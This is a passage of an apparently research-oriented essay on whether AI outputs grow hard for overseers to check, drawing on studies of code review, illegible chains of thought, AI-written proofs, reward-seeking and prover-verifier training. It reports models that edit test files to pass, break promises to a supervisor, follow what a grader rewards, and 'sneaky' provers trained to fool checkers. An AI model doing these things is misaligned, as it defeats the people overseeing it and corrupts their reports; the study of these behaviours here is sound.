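Lukassen and colleagues found that most of their changes mainly flipped verdicts the cheap judge had been unsure of. If this holds more widely, superficial features matter most when a judge cannot tell which answer is better. Judges are in that position more often when work is hard to check, which would increase the reward for padding, citations and confidence.

### Reviewing code that agents write

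Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged short programs one at a time, but a developer supervising an AI agent has to follow its plan, the commands it runs and the files it changes, often while the agent keeps working. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this is more than people can review carefully. Agents produce material faster than their users can read it, and users who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention.

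Experienced developers take shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues review. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The evaluators in the programming experiment made the same assumption about tests and were misled. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such approvals can be fed back into training, which would reinforce whatever the reviewer missed.

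Their paper argues for a position and draws partly on developers' own accounts, so it does not establish how many defects get through. Their argument does not require agents to write tangled code, because a reviewer with ten minutes may be unable to understand a change of several thousand lines even if every line is clear. Rewarding agents for finishing more work per approval would be enough to produce changes that large.

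*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that giving reviewers an AI assistant can backfire. The study collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 oversight problems, such as recognizing deception or unsafe plans by agents. Groups of three people without assistance were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI was right 65.3% of the time. Because people and the AI made different mistakes, people could in principle have corrected many of the AI's errors.

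People corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when the AI assisted them. On problems that the AI got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time on their own, but 20.6% of the time when the AI offered them three candidate answers. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount with a second method, in which the AI divided the task into parts. People did become more accurate on problems that the AI got right. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first method and to 84.9% with the second. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused these differences. None of these tasks is a full code review, but a reviewer who asks one AI to explain another's code could have the same problem, especially if both models make the same mistakes.

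To see whether agent-written code is becoming harder to review, a company could track the size of each change, the time reviewers spend on it, and the share of planted defects they miss. The planted defects are essential because the company otherwise couldn't tell sound code from code whose faults nobody has found.

### Separating obscurity from neglect

A decisive experiment would keep the tasks and the tests the same and vary what the overseer can see. Suppose researchers train four copies of a model on the same programming problems, with complete descriptions and plenty of room for the programs. Each copy earns its reward in a different way:

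| Copy | The program earns the reward if |
|---|---|
| A | it passes every test |
| B | it passes two simple tests |
| C | it passes the two simple tests and a reader approves the code |
| D | it passes the two simple tests and a reader approves a tidied version that behaves identically |

The comparison between C and D matters most. Tangled code can benefit copy C by hiding flaws from its reader, but it can't benefit copy D this way because D's reader never sees the tangle. If C's code becomes more tangled than D's, obscurity earns reward. If C's code becomes clearer than D's, the reader's suspicion of messy code outweighs the benefit of hiding flaws. If all four copies drift toward tangled code by the same amount, neglect is the likely cause. If B's code becomes tangled but A's does not, the weak tests are probably the cause.

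Tidying a program without changing what it does is difficult, so the researchers would have to run the original and tidied versions on many inputs to check that they produce the same outputs. They would also have to make sure the tidying doesn't fix or reveal the flaws that the reader is supposed to find.

The same pairs of programs could then supply the missing numbers for the approval model. Each evaluator would judge either the clear or the tangled version of a program, and the set would include both right and wrong programs. Suppose 60% of the programs are wrong, and tangling lowers the share of wrong programs that evaluators reject from 70% to 50% but raises the share of right programs they reject from 5% to 15%. Tangling would then add 12 percentage points to the overall approval rate through wrong programs and subtract 4 through right ones, for a net gain of 8. Repeating the test with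 an hour per program instead of ten minutes would show how much of that gain depends on haste.

Unlike experiments that reward a model only for convincing a checker, this design would always leave the model an honest way to earn its reward. If the code in copy C still became more tangled than the code in copy D, neither missing information nor a reward for deception could explain the difference.

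## Do outputs become illegible even when nobody is being persuaded?

If clarity erodes because nothing rewards it, work should become harder to read even when no reader's verdict affects the reward. The chain of thought, the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, provides a test. Developers shape it largely through outcome-based training, which rewards a correct final result whatever the reasoning looks like. For a math problem, a program compares only the model's final answer with the correct one. The model can't gain by misleading someone who reads its reasoning, because the reward doesn't depend on what a reader thinks.

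### Reasoning that nobody grades

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) used an AI judge to check the reasoning of 14 models for meaningless text. Three of them, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ, often lapsed into random words, meaningless phrases and non-English characters while reasoning, yet their final answers were coherent. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to reason less legibly. Legibility also fell as questions got harder.

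Neglecting legibility in training would produce roughly this pattern. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero almost entirely on whether its answers were right, which did little to keep its reasoning close to ordinary English. For R1, the company added examples of readable reasoning and a small reward for staying in one language, but Jose still found much of R1's reasoning illegible.

Claude models reasoned more legibly, and researchers disagree about why. Anthropic has said that it rewarded earlier Claude models partly on their reasoning, and that it trained later models on that reasoning before outcome-based training. This may have kept Claude's reasoning readable. Or the models may have started outcome-based training with a readable style that the training didn't push them to change.

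It is also unclear how common the nonsense is. Some people who have read hundreds of chains of thought from open models, including DeepSeek's, found them nearly always readable. The clearest exception is OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning included phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

### Does the unreadable text do any work?

Jose cut off chains of thought at a legibility threshold and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible text was helping. It might carry hidden information (steganography). Or it might be vestigial, meaning that it happened to accompany correct answers during training and the reward reinforced it along with them.

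The drop in accuracy does not show that the model uses the content of the illegible text, because cutting that text also shortens the reasoning, and models usually do worse with less reasoning. Harder questions might produce more illegible text because they require a denser private notation, but they also lead to longer reasoning, which has more room to drift. A better test would replace the illegible text with filler of the same length. If accuracy recovered, the model would have needed only the added length.

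Shorthand in a model's reasoning can take more tokens than the full words. DeepSeek penalized its V3.2 model for long reasoning, and in puzzles about animals the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". The model reads "Dog" as one token but "Dg" as two, and one passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the full words. The model also made a Chinese spelling mistake that people make when they type phonetically. It seems to have been imitating hurried human notes rather than inventing a more efficient language.

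Most of the repetition in o3 seems to have come from later safety training. Even before that training, some ordinary words had acquired unusual meanings, so a reader could recognize every word and still misunderstand the reasoning.

Reasoning in good English can also be useless to a checker. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures two ways this can happen. Suppose a model has to work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 2:40 and takes 95 minutes.

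- **Causal importance** is how much the reasoning affects the answer. The model might write that 95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes, then answer 4:15. If it would have given the same answer without writing that sentence, the sentence has little causal importance.
- **Sufficiency** is whether a checker can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. If the model writes only that the journey takes over an hour and a half, so the train must arrive after 4:10, a checker can follow the argument but can't tell whether the answer is 4:15 or 4:20.

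The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on reasoning puzzles. Rewarding correct answers made the models more accurate but did not reliably improve the causal importance or sufficiency of their reasoning. When they also rewarded those two measures, both improved with no loss of accuracy. So on these puzzles, the models produced uninformative reasoning because only correct answers were rewarded, not because they needed it to get the right answers. A little training on worked examples beforehand also helped. The result may not carry over to R1 or o3 on much harder questions, where a private notation would be more useful.

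### Can a weaker model follow the reasoning?

An AI judge's opinion of how readable a text is gives only indirect evidence of whether anyone can use it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had small models continue the reasoning of larger ones and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. The study covers 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, on competition math, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests.

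The main measure, transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy as it sees more of the reasoning. Suppose it sees a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of a chain of thought. If its accuracy is 20%, 50%, 70% and 80%, the average is 55%. If its accuracy is 20%, 20%, 20% and 80%, the average is 35%. The small model is equally accurate in both cases once it sees the full chain of thought, but in the second case the earlier parts help it little.

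A model could score well on this measure by announcing the answer at the start, so a second measure tracks how evenly the help is spread. It is 100% if the small model is equally likely to reach its first correct answer at each point, and 0% if it always does so at the same point. Roytburg and colleagues also measured efficiency by counting words, steps, near-repeats of earlier steps (such as working out the same sum twice), and steps that abandoned an approach (such as "no, try factoring instead").

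| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

The abstract reports that the best-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. That fits OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, but two of the four most accurate models rank first and third. Across all 12 models, transfer utility had a correlation of only −0.39 with accuracy, compared with +0.68 with length. Models that write more tend to show more of their steps, so training a model to be brief may make its reasoning harder to follow.

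R1 and QwQ rank third and fourth, although Jose found their reasoning often illegible. This may be because Roytburg and colleagues measured transfer utility only on problems that all the large models had solved, which were probably easier, and easier questions produce less nonsense. A small model may also be able to pick out the useful steps from text that a judge would mark down. A long, messy chain of thought can therefore be more useful to a checker than a short one that skips steps.

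Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether chains of thought were correct. On math problems, the small models raised fewer false alarms about reasoning with high transfer utility. On the logic puzzles, they also raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more errors. On the science questions, transfer utility made no clear difference after controlling for length. A small model that doesn't know a chemistry fact can't verify it by reading the steps around it.

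Some mistakes were hard to catch even though no reward had favored hiding them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, small models scored 0.83 at finding errors researchers had planted in GPT-OSS-120B's math reasoning, but only 0.47 at finding errors GPT-OSS-120B had made itself. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, the scores were 0.93 and 0.80. The models' own errors came from harder problems. That may explain part of the drop, but not why it was much larger for GPT-OSS-120B.

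The study also provides fairly direct evidence of neglect. On problems that every large model had solved, scores from three reward models barely correlated with transfer utility, so training against them would apparently do little to encourage or discourage reasoning that a weaker model can use.

### Proofs that are correct and unread

A computer can check a mathematical proof that no person has read. The mathematician Terence Tao argues that the work is not finished at that point. In his Stanford talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he distinguished between finding a proof, verifying it and digesting it. To digest a proof is to understand its main ideas, how it relates to earlier work, how someone might have come up with it, and what new questions it makes answerable.

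Finding, verifying and digesting a proof used to require comparable effort. Someone who had spent months finding a proof usually understood it by the end. AI has made finding and verifying proofs much faster, but not digesting them. Tao calls the result "proof indigestion", and describes a proof that nobody understands as "two-thirds of a proof". He would count a problem as solved when someone can give a talk on the solution and answer questions about it.

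In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes the backlog on a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site's list of AI contributions awaiting assessment used to have one or two entries, but had about 20 by the time of his talk. People often posted a proof with a note that they had no time to check it, and by August some had said they weren't qualified to.

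Part of the difficulty is how AI systems write. Tao finds that their proofs often cover trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly. In the Stanford talk, he mentioned a correct ten-page proof that included a standard result about prime numbers, Mertens's theorem, without naming it. A human author would have cited the theorem in a few words, but in this proof it looked like a central part of the argument.

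Better prose might not be enough to make a proof legible. Human authors usually leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Tao worries that AI polishing removes these signs, making a proof easy to read but hard to learn from.

AI proofs also differ from human ones in structure, and this difference doesn't depend on fooling a reader. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results they cited. In their citations, AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as they were to human proofs. AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs.

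Mathematicians also have little incentive to clean up AI-generated proofs. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, writes that human work often goes through a messy stage too, but that people try not to leave it there. The community gives less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, so someone who explains an AI system's solution can expect little credit, even though most of the work remains.

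### One result absorbed in a day, another still unread

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, the conjecture held, it never sends any two points to the same place. On July 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables that he had obtained with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Written with $x$, $y$ and $z$, the three numbers it produces are

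$$(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),$$
$$y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),$$
$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.$$

Anyone can confirm by arithmetic that the map sends the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Showing that nearby points stay apart takes another short calculation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a machine-checked verification dated the day of the announcement.

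The calculation shows that the example works but not why. As Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, posted the next day, it looks at first like a "massive miracle", because more than a thousand terms have to cancel. The underlying idea turns out to be familiar from school algebra. Consider three ways to split the same cubic into a linear factor and a quadratic one:

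$$(x-1)(x^2-5x+6) = (x-2)(x^2-4x+3) = (x-3)(x^2-3x+2).$$

Three different pairs multiply to the same cubic, just as the counterexample sends three points to one place. But if the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, so we can still tell which root belonged to the linear factor, and nearby pairs therefore give different cubics. The rest of the construction turns a suitable collection of these pairs into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao checked by calculation that this works but had no fully satisfying geometric explanation.

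Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been much harder to understand, though mathematicians had only had it for two weeks by early December and may still come to understand it. Both results are correct, and the same mathematician produced them with models from the same company. The main difference is that a counterexample can be a single short object, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to cover infinitely many cases.

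Other AI results became readable because people worked to make them so. In January 2026, an AI system called Aristotle produced a machine-checked proof for one of Erdős's problems. Within days, a mathematician ran the system again to simplify the proof, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents a readable version extracted with ChatGPT's help. The original was therefore harder to read than it needed to be. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) describes an AI proof that was valid from the start but that mathematicians improved significantly as they discussed and digested it. The researchers who disproved the HRT conjecture, a problem about combinations of shifted waves, used AI to help find their counterexample but wrote the final arguments by hand. In *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, Tao (2026) praises their readable overview.

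Before machine checking, mathematicians were reluctant to accept a proof that nobody could follow. Cohn cites Shinichi Mochizuki, whose claimed proof of the ABC conjecture has had little impact because other mathematicians haven't been able to fully understand it. In terms of the approval model, they withheld approval from work they couldn't judge. A proof checker can verify a proof whether or not anyone understands it, so obscurity neither hurts nor helps the producer.

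### Mistakes in proofs that people have to read

Many AI proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose, where an invalid step can go unnoticed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking system, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints released by OpenAI. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The preprints' main conclusions still held after correction.

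In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in algebra and a second AI system reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

These cases show that a broken proof can pass several rounds of review. They do not show that poor exposition caused the reviewers to miss the mistakes, since reviewers also miss mistakes in clear human papers and nobody compared clear and unclear versions of the same proofs. If a developer used such reviews as a training reward, training could begin to reinforce an unclear style that first appeared through neglect, because that style hid errors.

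Rewarding clear explanations may not solve the problem, because a reader who judges clarity can also be fooled. When someone asked whether developers could use human feedback to train models to digest proofs, Tao said no. He said models would learn to write papers that look like explanations but mislead readers and emphasize the wrong things.

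## How far does the comparison between a bank and a trained model hold?

Banks and models in training can both earn more when an overseer misjudges their work, but they differ in ways that affect how far the finance evidence applies to models. Unlike a model in training, a bank knows what it is selling and can be sued by its customers. A developer also controls a model's reward in a way that no customer controls a bank's profits. Some of these differences make deliberate complexity more likely in models than in banks, and others make it less likely.

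### Choosing complexity or stumbling on it

A bank that adds a condition to a payoff formula has usually worked out what the condition is worth. Training involves no such calculation, so complexity spreads only if the model happens to produce a more complex output and that output happens to earn more reward.

A bank can adopt a profitable design that nobody has tried, but training is unlikely to find such a design if the model never produces anything close to it. A bank can also complicate only the products whose flaws it wants to hide, which a model can't do unless it knows which of its outputs are wrong.

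But because training has no plan, complexity is also harder to deter. A bank may drop a misleading product because it fears a fine, even if no regulator has fined it yet. Training responds only to penalties that lower the reward during training. A regulator who suspects a bank can also look for emails about what customers won't notice. There may be no such record for a model, because training can favor a misleading style without anyone writing down the reason.

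### Do models learn to please the grader?

The difference would shrink if training taught models what their graders (the automated processes that score their output) reward, and models acted on it. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one hand-picked example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

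Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that optimizes for its grader's preferences and one that optimizes for its developer's preferences behave identically whenever those preferences match. Describing a different grader in the prompt is unreliable because the model may recognize the test. The researchers instead trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI leaders who want double ones, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

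Suppose the first copy then uses single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. This 50-percentage-point gap would show that the model follows what the grader rewards over what its users want. Documents about the grader alone would not have shown this, because a model might infer that its users want whatever the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 (versions saved at different stages of training) from a run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set these three against one another.

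They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents made the late checkpoint honest when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. They did not cause its dishonesty in the 87% condition, since it had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents.

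Models that had learned to cheat were more sensitive to the grader too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

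This is good evidence that training can make a model follow its grader, but how general the effect is is less clear. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the growth was small or uncertain on two of the four main evaluations. The researchers also had to revise their documents and training method extensively before they got reliable results. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people have defined reward-seekers too loosely, and that several similar motives are at least as plausible. The experiments cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues reward as a means to something else.

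The experiments also did not involve complexity. But a reward-seeking model could write tangled code because it had learned that its grader misses more flaws in such code, as a bank might do with its products. If it learned that the grader rewards clarity, it might write clear code, though perhaps only where it expected a grader to look. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the research, warns that training against bad behavior may change only what the model believes about rewards.

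### What each side stands to lose

Evaluators might be more careless than households buying investments, because an evaluator who approves a bad program loses at most a bonus, while a household that buys a bad investment loses its own money. But evaluators can also learn much faster, because a developer can give them problems with known answers, tell them how they did and pay them for accuracy. A household may buy such an investment only once in several years, and when it matures, a poor return could be due to the markup or to bad luck in the market.

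Producers' incentives also differ. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for central bankers, the economist Markus Brunnermeier points out that a trader who breaches a limit risks dismissal or prosecution. An AI system has no career or reputation to protect in this sense. It responds to its objective, training, operating constraints and available information.

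His example is a trading system that maximizes returns subject to a limit on value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in 100. Suppose that two portfolios both have a value-at-risk of $1 million, but on the one day in 100 when losses exceed that amount, the first loses $1.2 million and the second loses $50 million. They are equally risky by this measure, so the system will choose the second if it earns slightly more on ordinary days. The system does not intend to hide the risk, but a human trader might have worried about what would happen to her after a $50 million loss.

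The company that trains a model faces lawsuits and can lose customers. This affects the model only if the company changes the training in response, for instance by paying for more careful checks.

The developer seems to benefit from the model having no rivals. In Carlin's model and in Ellison and Wolitzky's, firms make prices more obscure to keep buyers from going to competitors. A model in training has no customers to keep. Gabaix and Laibson's hotels gain nothing by warning guests about hidden charges, whereas a developer gets a better model by teaching its evaluators to catch more errors. The developer gains less from this if it mainly wants to please its users, who may be no better than the evaluators at recognizing bad work.

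### Many attempts against the same judge

Training can exploit advantages too small for a bank to notice. Suppose that overseers approve 30% of simple flawed work and 32% of complex flawed work. A bank that compared 100 products of each kind would probably miss this difference, because chance would typically shift the measured gap by 6 or 7 percentage points. With 100,000 of each, chance would typically shift it by only 0.2 points, so the advantage would be clear. A large training run can score many more outputs than the number of products in Célérier and Vallée's whole sample.

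A reward model also keeps the same weaknesses throughout a training run, unless the developer updates it. Buyers who overpay, by contrast, sometimes learn from it, and regulators change the rules, as they did for Indian mutual funds. If the reward model favors complexity, training has many chances to reinforce complex outputs.

However, the developer can also repeat the process by retraining the model with a different reward, whereas the Indian regulator couldn't rerun the same two years under different rules. The developer can plant errors to test whether tangling earns a higher reward, and change the reward if it does.

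These tests are the developer's greatest advantage over a financial regulator, but they have limits. Problems with known answers tend to be easier than the ones developers most need help with. Planted errors can also be easier to find than a model's own errors, as Roytburg and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-120B. Brunnermeier notes that if a model can tell a test from ordinary use, passing the test may be weaker evidence of how it will behave later. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, could behave well in a test because its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

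### When the overseer lacks the concepts

The comparison so far assumes that an overseer with enough time and expertise could follow the producer's work. In a paper he presented at the Jackson Hole symposium in August 2026, Brunnermeier considers what would happen to finance if people could not follow the work even in principle. His analysis of this bad scenario is speculative, not a forecast, and he thinks the advantages of AI for finance probably outweigh the risks.

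The usual problem in finance is asymmetric information, where one party knows facts the other does not. Two traders may disagree about whether the next interest rate change will be an increase because one has better data. They still agree on what an increase is, so the better-informed trader could explain her reasons. Crédit Agricole and the buyers of Fixeo were in a similar position, since a patient adviser could have explained every clause and the odds behind it.

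Asymmetric understanding is a deeper problem. In Brunnermeier's definition, someone understands something well enough to answer a question if learning more true details about it would not change the answer. Doctors understood aspirin well enough to prescribe it long before scientists explained in 1971 how it works, because the explanation did not change how they prescribed it. Understanding is asymmetric when one party can reliably anticipate the other's responses, while the other's best account of the first party is systematically wrong. An AI agent trained on much of what people have written could be in the stronger position. Unlike aspirin, it may also adapt to the people studying it, which would make its past behavior a less reliable guide.

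Brunnermeier illustrates this with a game of Go from the March 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. The commentators knew the rules and could see the whole board, but they lacked the way of evaluating positions that would have shown them the move was good. Brunnermeier writes that the asymmetry dissolved when they later worked out the move's logic.

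The example also shows why it is sometimes harmless for one side to understand more than the other. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can see who won, just as a proof checker can verify a proof that causes what Tao calls proof indigestion. The danger is greater when the result comes late or is hard to measure, as with long-term investment advice. A tangled program seems closer to a bank's payoff formula than to move 37, because its reviewers know the language it is written in and could usually work out what it does with enough time.

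### Why monitoring might fail

An employer who can't observe how hard an employee works can inspect some of the work and draw conclusions from it. Brunnermeier argues that this fails when the AI agent's whole way of making decisions is hidden, because the employer can't interpret what she observes. Requiring a person to approve important actions doesn't solve the problem either. Frequent requests wear down the approver's attention, as Mitchell and colleagues also warn, and if she can't understand an action, she approves it blindly, which leaves someone liable for an action that nobody controls.

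Brunnermeier is equally skeptical of asking the agent to explain itself. In standard economic theory, a contract can often make it worthwhile for people to reveal what they know. For example, if an insurer offers a cheap policy with a large deductible and an expensive one with a small deductible, careful drivers will choose the first and so reveal that they are careful. He says that nothing comparable makes an AI agent's explanation truthful. The explanation comes from the same opaque process as the decision, and the agent may even have been unclear for strategic reasons.

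This seems too strong as a general claim about monitoring. An overseer can learn a lot about a program by running it on many inputs, even if she doesn't know how the model came to write it. Brunnermeier himself recommends checking a model's explanations by varying its inputs and testing its behavior. A developer can also compare explanations with known facts and reward the accurate ones, although a reward-seeking model might then be accurate only where it predicts that someone will check. His argument is strongest for agents that act in markets, where nobody can replay a day to see what they would have done otherwise.

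His main remedy is to replace finely tuned rules with strict, simple ones. A detailed rule gives a clever opponent more exceptions and thresholds to exploit, and the regulator can adjust it sensibly only if she understands how the opponent will respond. He cites Gabriel Carroll's 2015 result that an employer who doesn't know everything an employee could do gets the best guaranteed outcome by paying the employee a fixed share of output. A bonus scheme with many targets might do better if the employer has guessed the employee's options correctly, but much worse if she hasn't.

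Brunnermeier admits that simple rules penalize good risks along with bad ones. Similarly, an overseer who rejects all complex work discards some that is sound. Brunnermeier would also divide markets so that people can keep trading in a slower one if AI trading fails. He would bar companies from releasing an AI model to the public until supervisors have a more capable one.

Central bankers took the paper as a prompt for discussion rather than a plan. According to Saphir, who covered the symposium for Reuters, Boston Fed President Susan Collins said that papers that present such stark alternatives can help the debate, but she and others were more concerned with more immediate problems.

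The economist Raghuram Rajan doubted that the problem is so new (Rajan, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*). People are also hard to explain and often pursue the wrong goals, and finance copes with tools that work without anyone having to understand the people involved. A lender who holds a house as collateral doesn't need to understand the borrower's thinking. A model in training has no collateral to offer, but the company that sells its work does.

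### Can AI help overseers read?

Rajan also asks whether people are competing against AI, or against other people with AI helping both sides. This question is the strongest reply to Brunnermeier, and it applies to banks as well as models. An AI assistant could explain Fixeo's four outcomes to a household and estimate the chance of each. Brunnermeier agrees that AI could help regulators read and check far more documents than any human examiner could. But AI also makes it nearly free to produce new documents and products, so he expects checking to become the bottleneck.

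In the approval model, an assistant weakens the incentive for complexity only if it helps overseers more with complex work than with simple work. It may do so, because an AI reader doesn't lose focus partway through a long document. But if Arora and colleagues' assumption about how hard it is to find a well-hidden trap holds, no reader could do much about one.

One widely discussed finding in favor of AI readers comes from a paper that has since been withdrawn. In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures were much shorter than the originals and better explained the stock market's reactions. They also used the summaries to measure how bloated each disclosure was, and reported that more bloat was associated with less efficient prices. They withdrew the paper in October 2025 because one of them had tried and failed to replicate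 the key results. The finding may still be right, but the paper is no longer evidence for it.

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still lead its reader to a different decision than the original would. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) tests for this by having a model read either a company's disclosure or a compressed version of it. The model then estimates the chances that the evidence points to a loss of more than 5% on the shares over the next quarter, a gain of more than 5%, or something in between. Suppose it puts the chance of a large loss at 40% after reading the full disclosure and 15% after reading the summary. The summary has probably left out or softened a warning, which a check for factual accuracy might miss.

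Shi and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant can also make people worse at catching its mistakes. It is most useful when it notices things that both the overseer and the producer missed.

### When the reader misses what the producer missed

An AI reader may miss the same errors as the producer if the two are copies of the same model or learned from similar data. Suppose two models each miss 20% of the errors in a set of programs. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will catch 80% of the errors that the first missed, and only 4% of all errors will get past both. But if 15% get past both, the second catches only a quarter of what the first missed. Testing each model separately would not reveal the difference, because each misses 20% in both cases.

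Rajan, considering whether AI traders would all act alike, gives a small demonstration that AI systems differ. He asked three chatbots to make "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegant. ChatGPT changed a few words, Claude wrote a new verse, and Gemini turned it into prose. He also cites research suggesting that differences in design and training make coordination harder. But models that write differently can still overlook the same bug. To find out whether two models do, a developer would have to give them the same flawed programs and count the errors both miss.

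The producer and the reader can also fail together because they lack the same information. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, neither model had the full text of the story, so a more capable reader would have had the same problem.

Using a different model as the reader helps only until its verdict becomes the reward. Training then favors whatever that reader accepts, including errors that the producer would not have made at first. A developer can use a second reader only for testing. If the first reader's approval keeps rising while the second finds as many errors as before, the producer is probably learning to make errors that the first reader misses.

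## Can models be trained to produce work that weaker checkers can verify?

Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model to solve math problems and a much smaller one to check the solutions. They kept retraining the checker on wrong solutions designed to fool it, to keep the large model from exploiting the weaknesses of a checker that never changed. They wanted to know whether solutions clear enough for the small model would also be easier for people to judge.

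### When only the answer counts

For comparison, a model was trained without a checker and rewarded only for correct final answers to grade-school math problems. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it worked out each answer in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. Eventually the solutions reached the maximum length, and accuracy dropped sharply.

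In the main human test in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors judged solutions from before this training and from two points during it. They had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, to decide whether the whole solution was valid. They were slower with the trained model's solutions and made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimized ones.

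The decline was steepest on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most. Readers' judgments had not affected the reward, so ignoring readers during training was enough to cause the decline. People given more than 45 seconds would probably have done better, and these contractors had little incentive to be careful because they earned the same whether or not they were right.

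### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

The alternative that Kirchner and colleagues tested comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. In that theory, the two conditions of checkability are called completeness (the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions) and soundness (it accepts no incorrect ones). In the approval model, a verifier that met both conditions would never reject the helpful prover's work ($r = 0$) and would catch every flaw ($d = 1$), whatever a prover tried.

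Training alternates between two phases:

1. The researchers train a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The solutions come from the original large model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train a large model, the prover, against that verifier. A prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are convincing and right, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are convincing and wrong.

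Both models restart each round, so only the collection of solutions carries over. If a trick fools one verifier, the next verifier trains on examples of it labeled as wrong.

OpenAI illustrates the game with a simple problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly and then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All its multiplication was correct, so a checker had to compare the solution with the problem to find the mistake.

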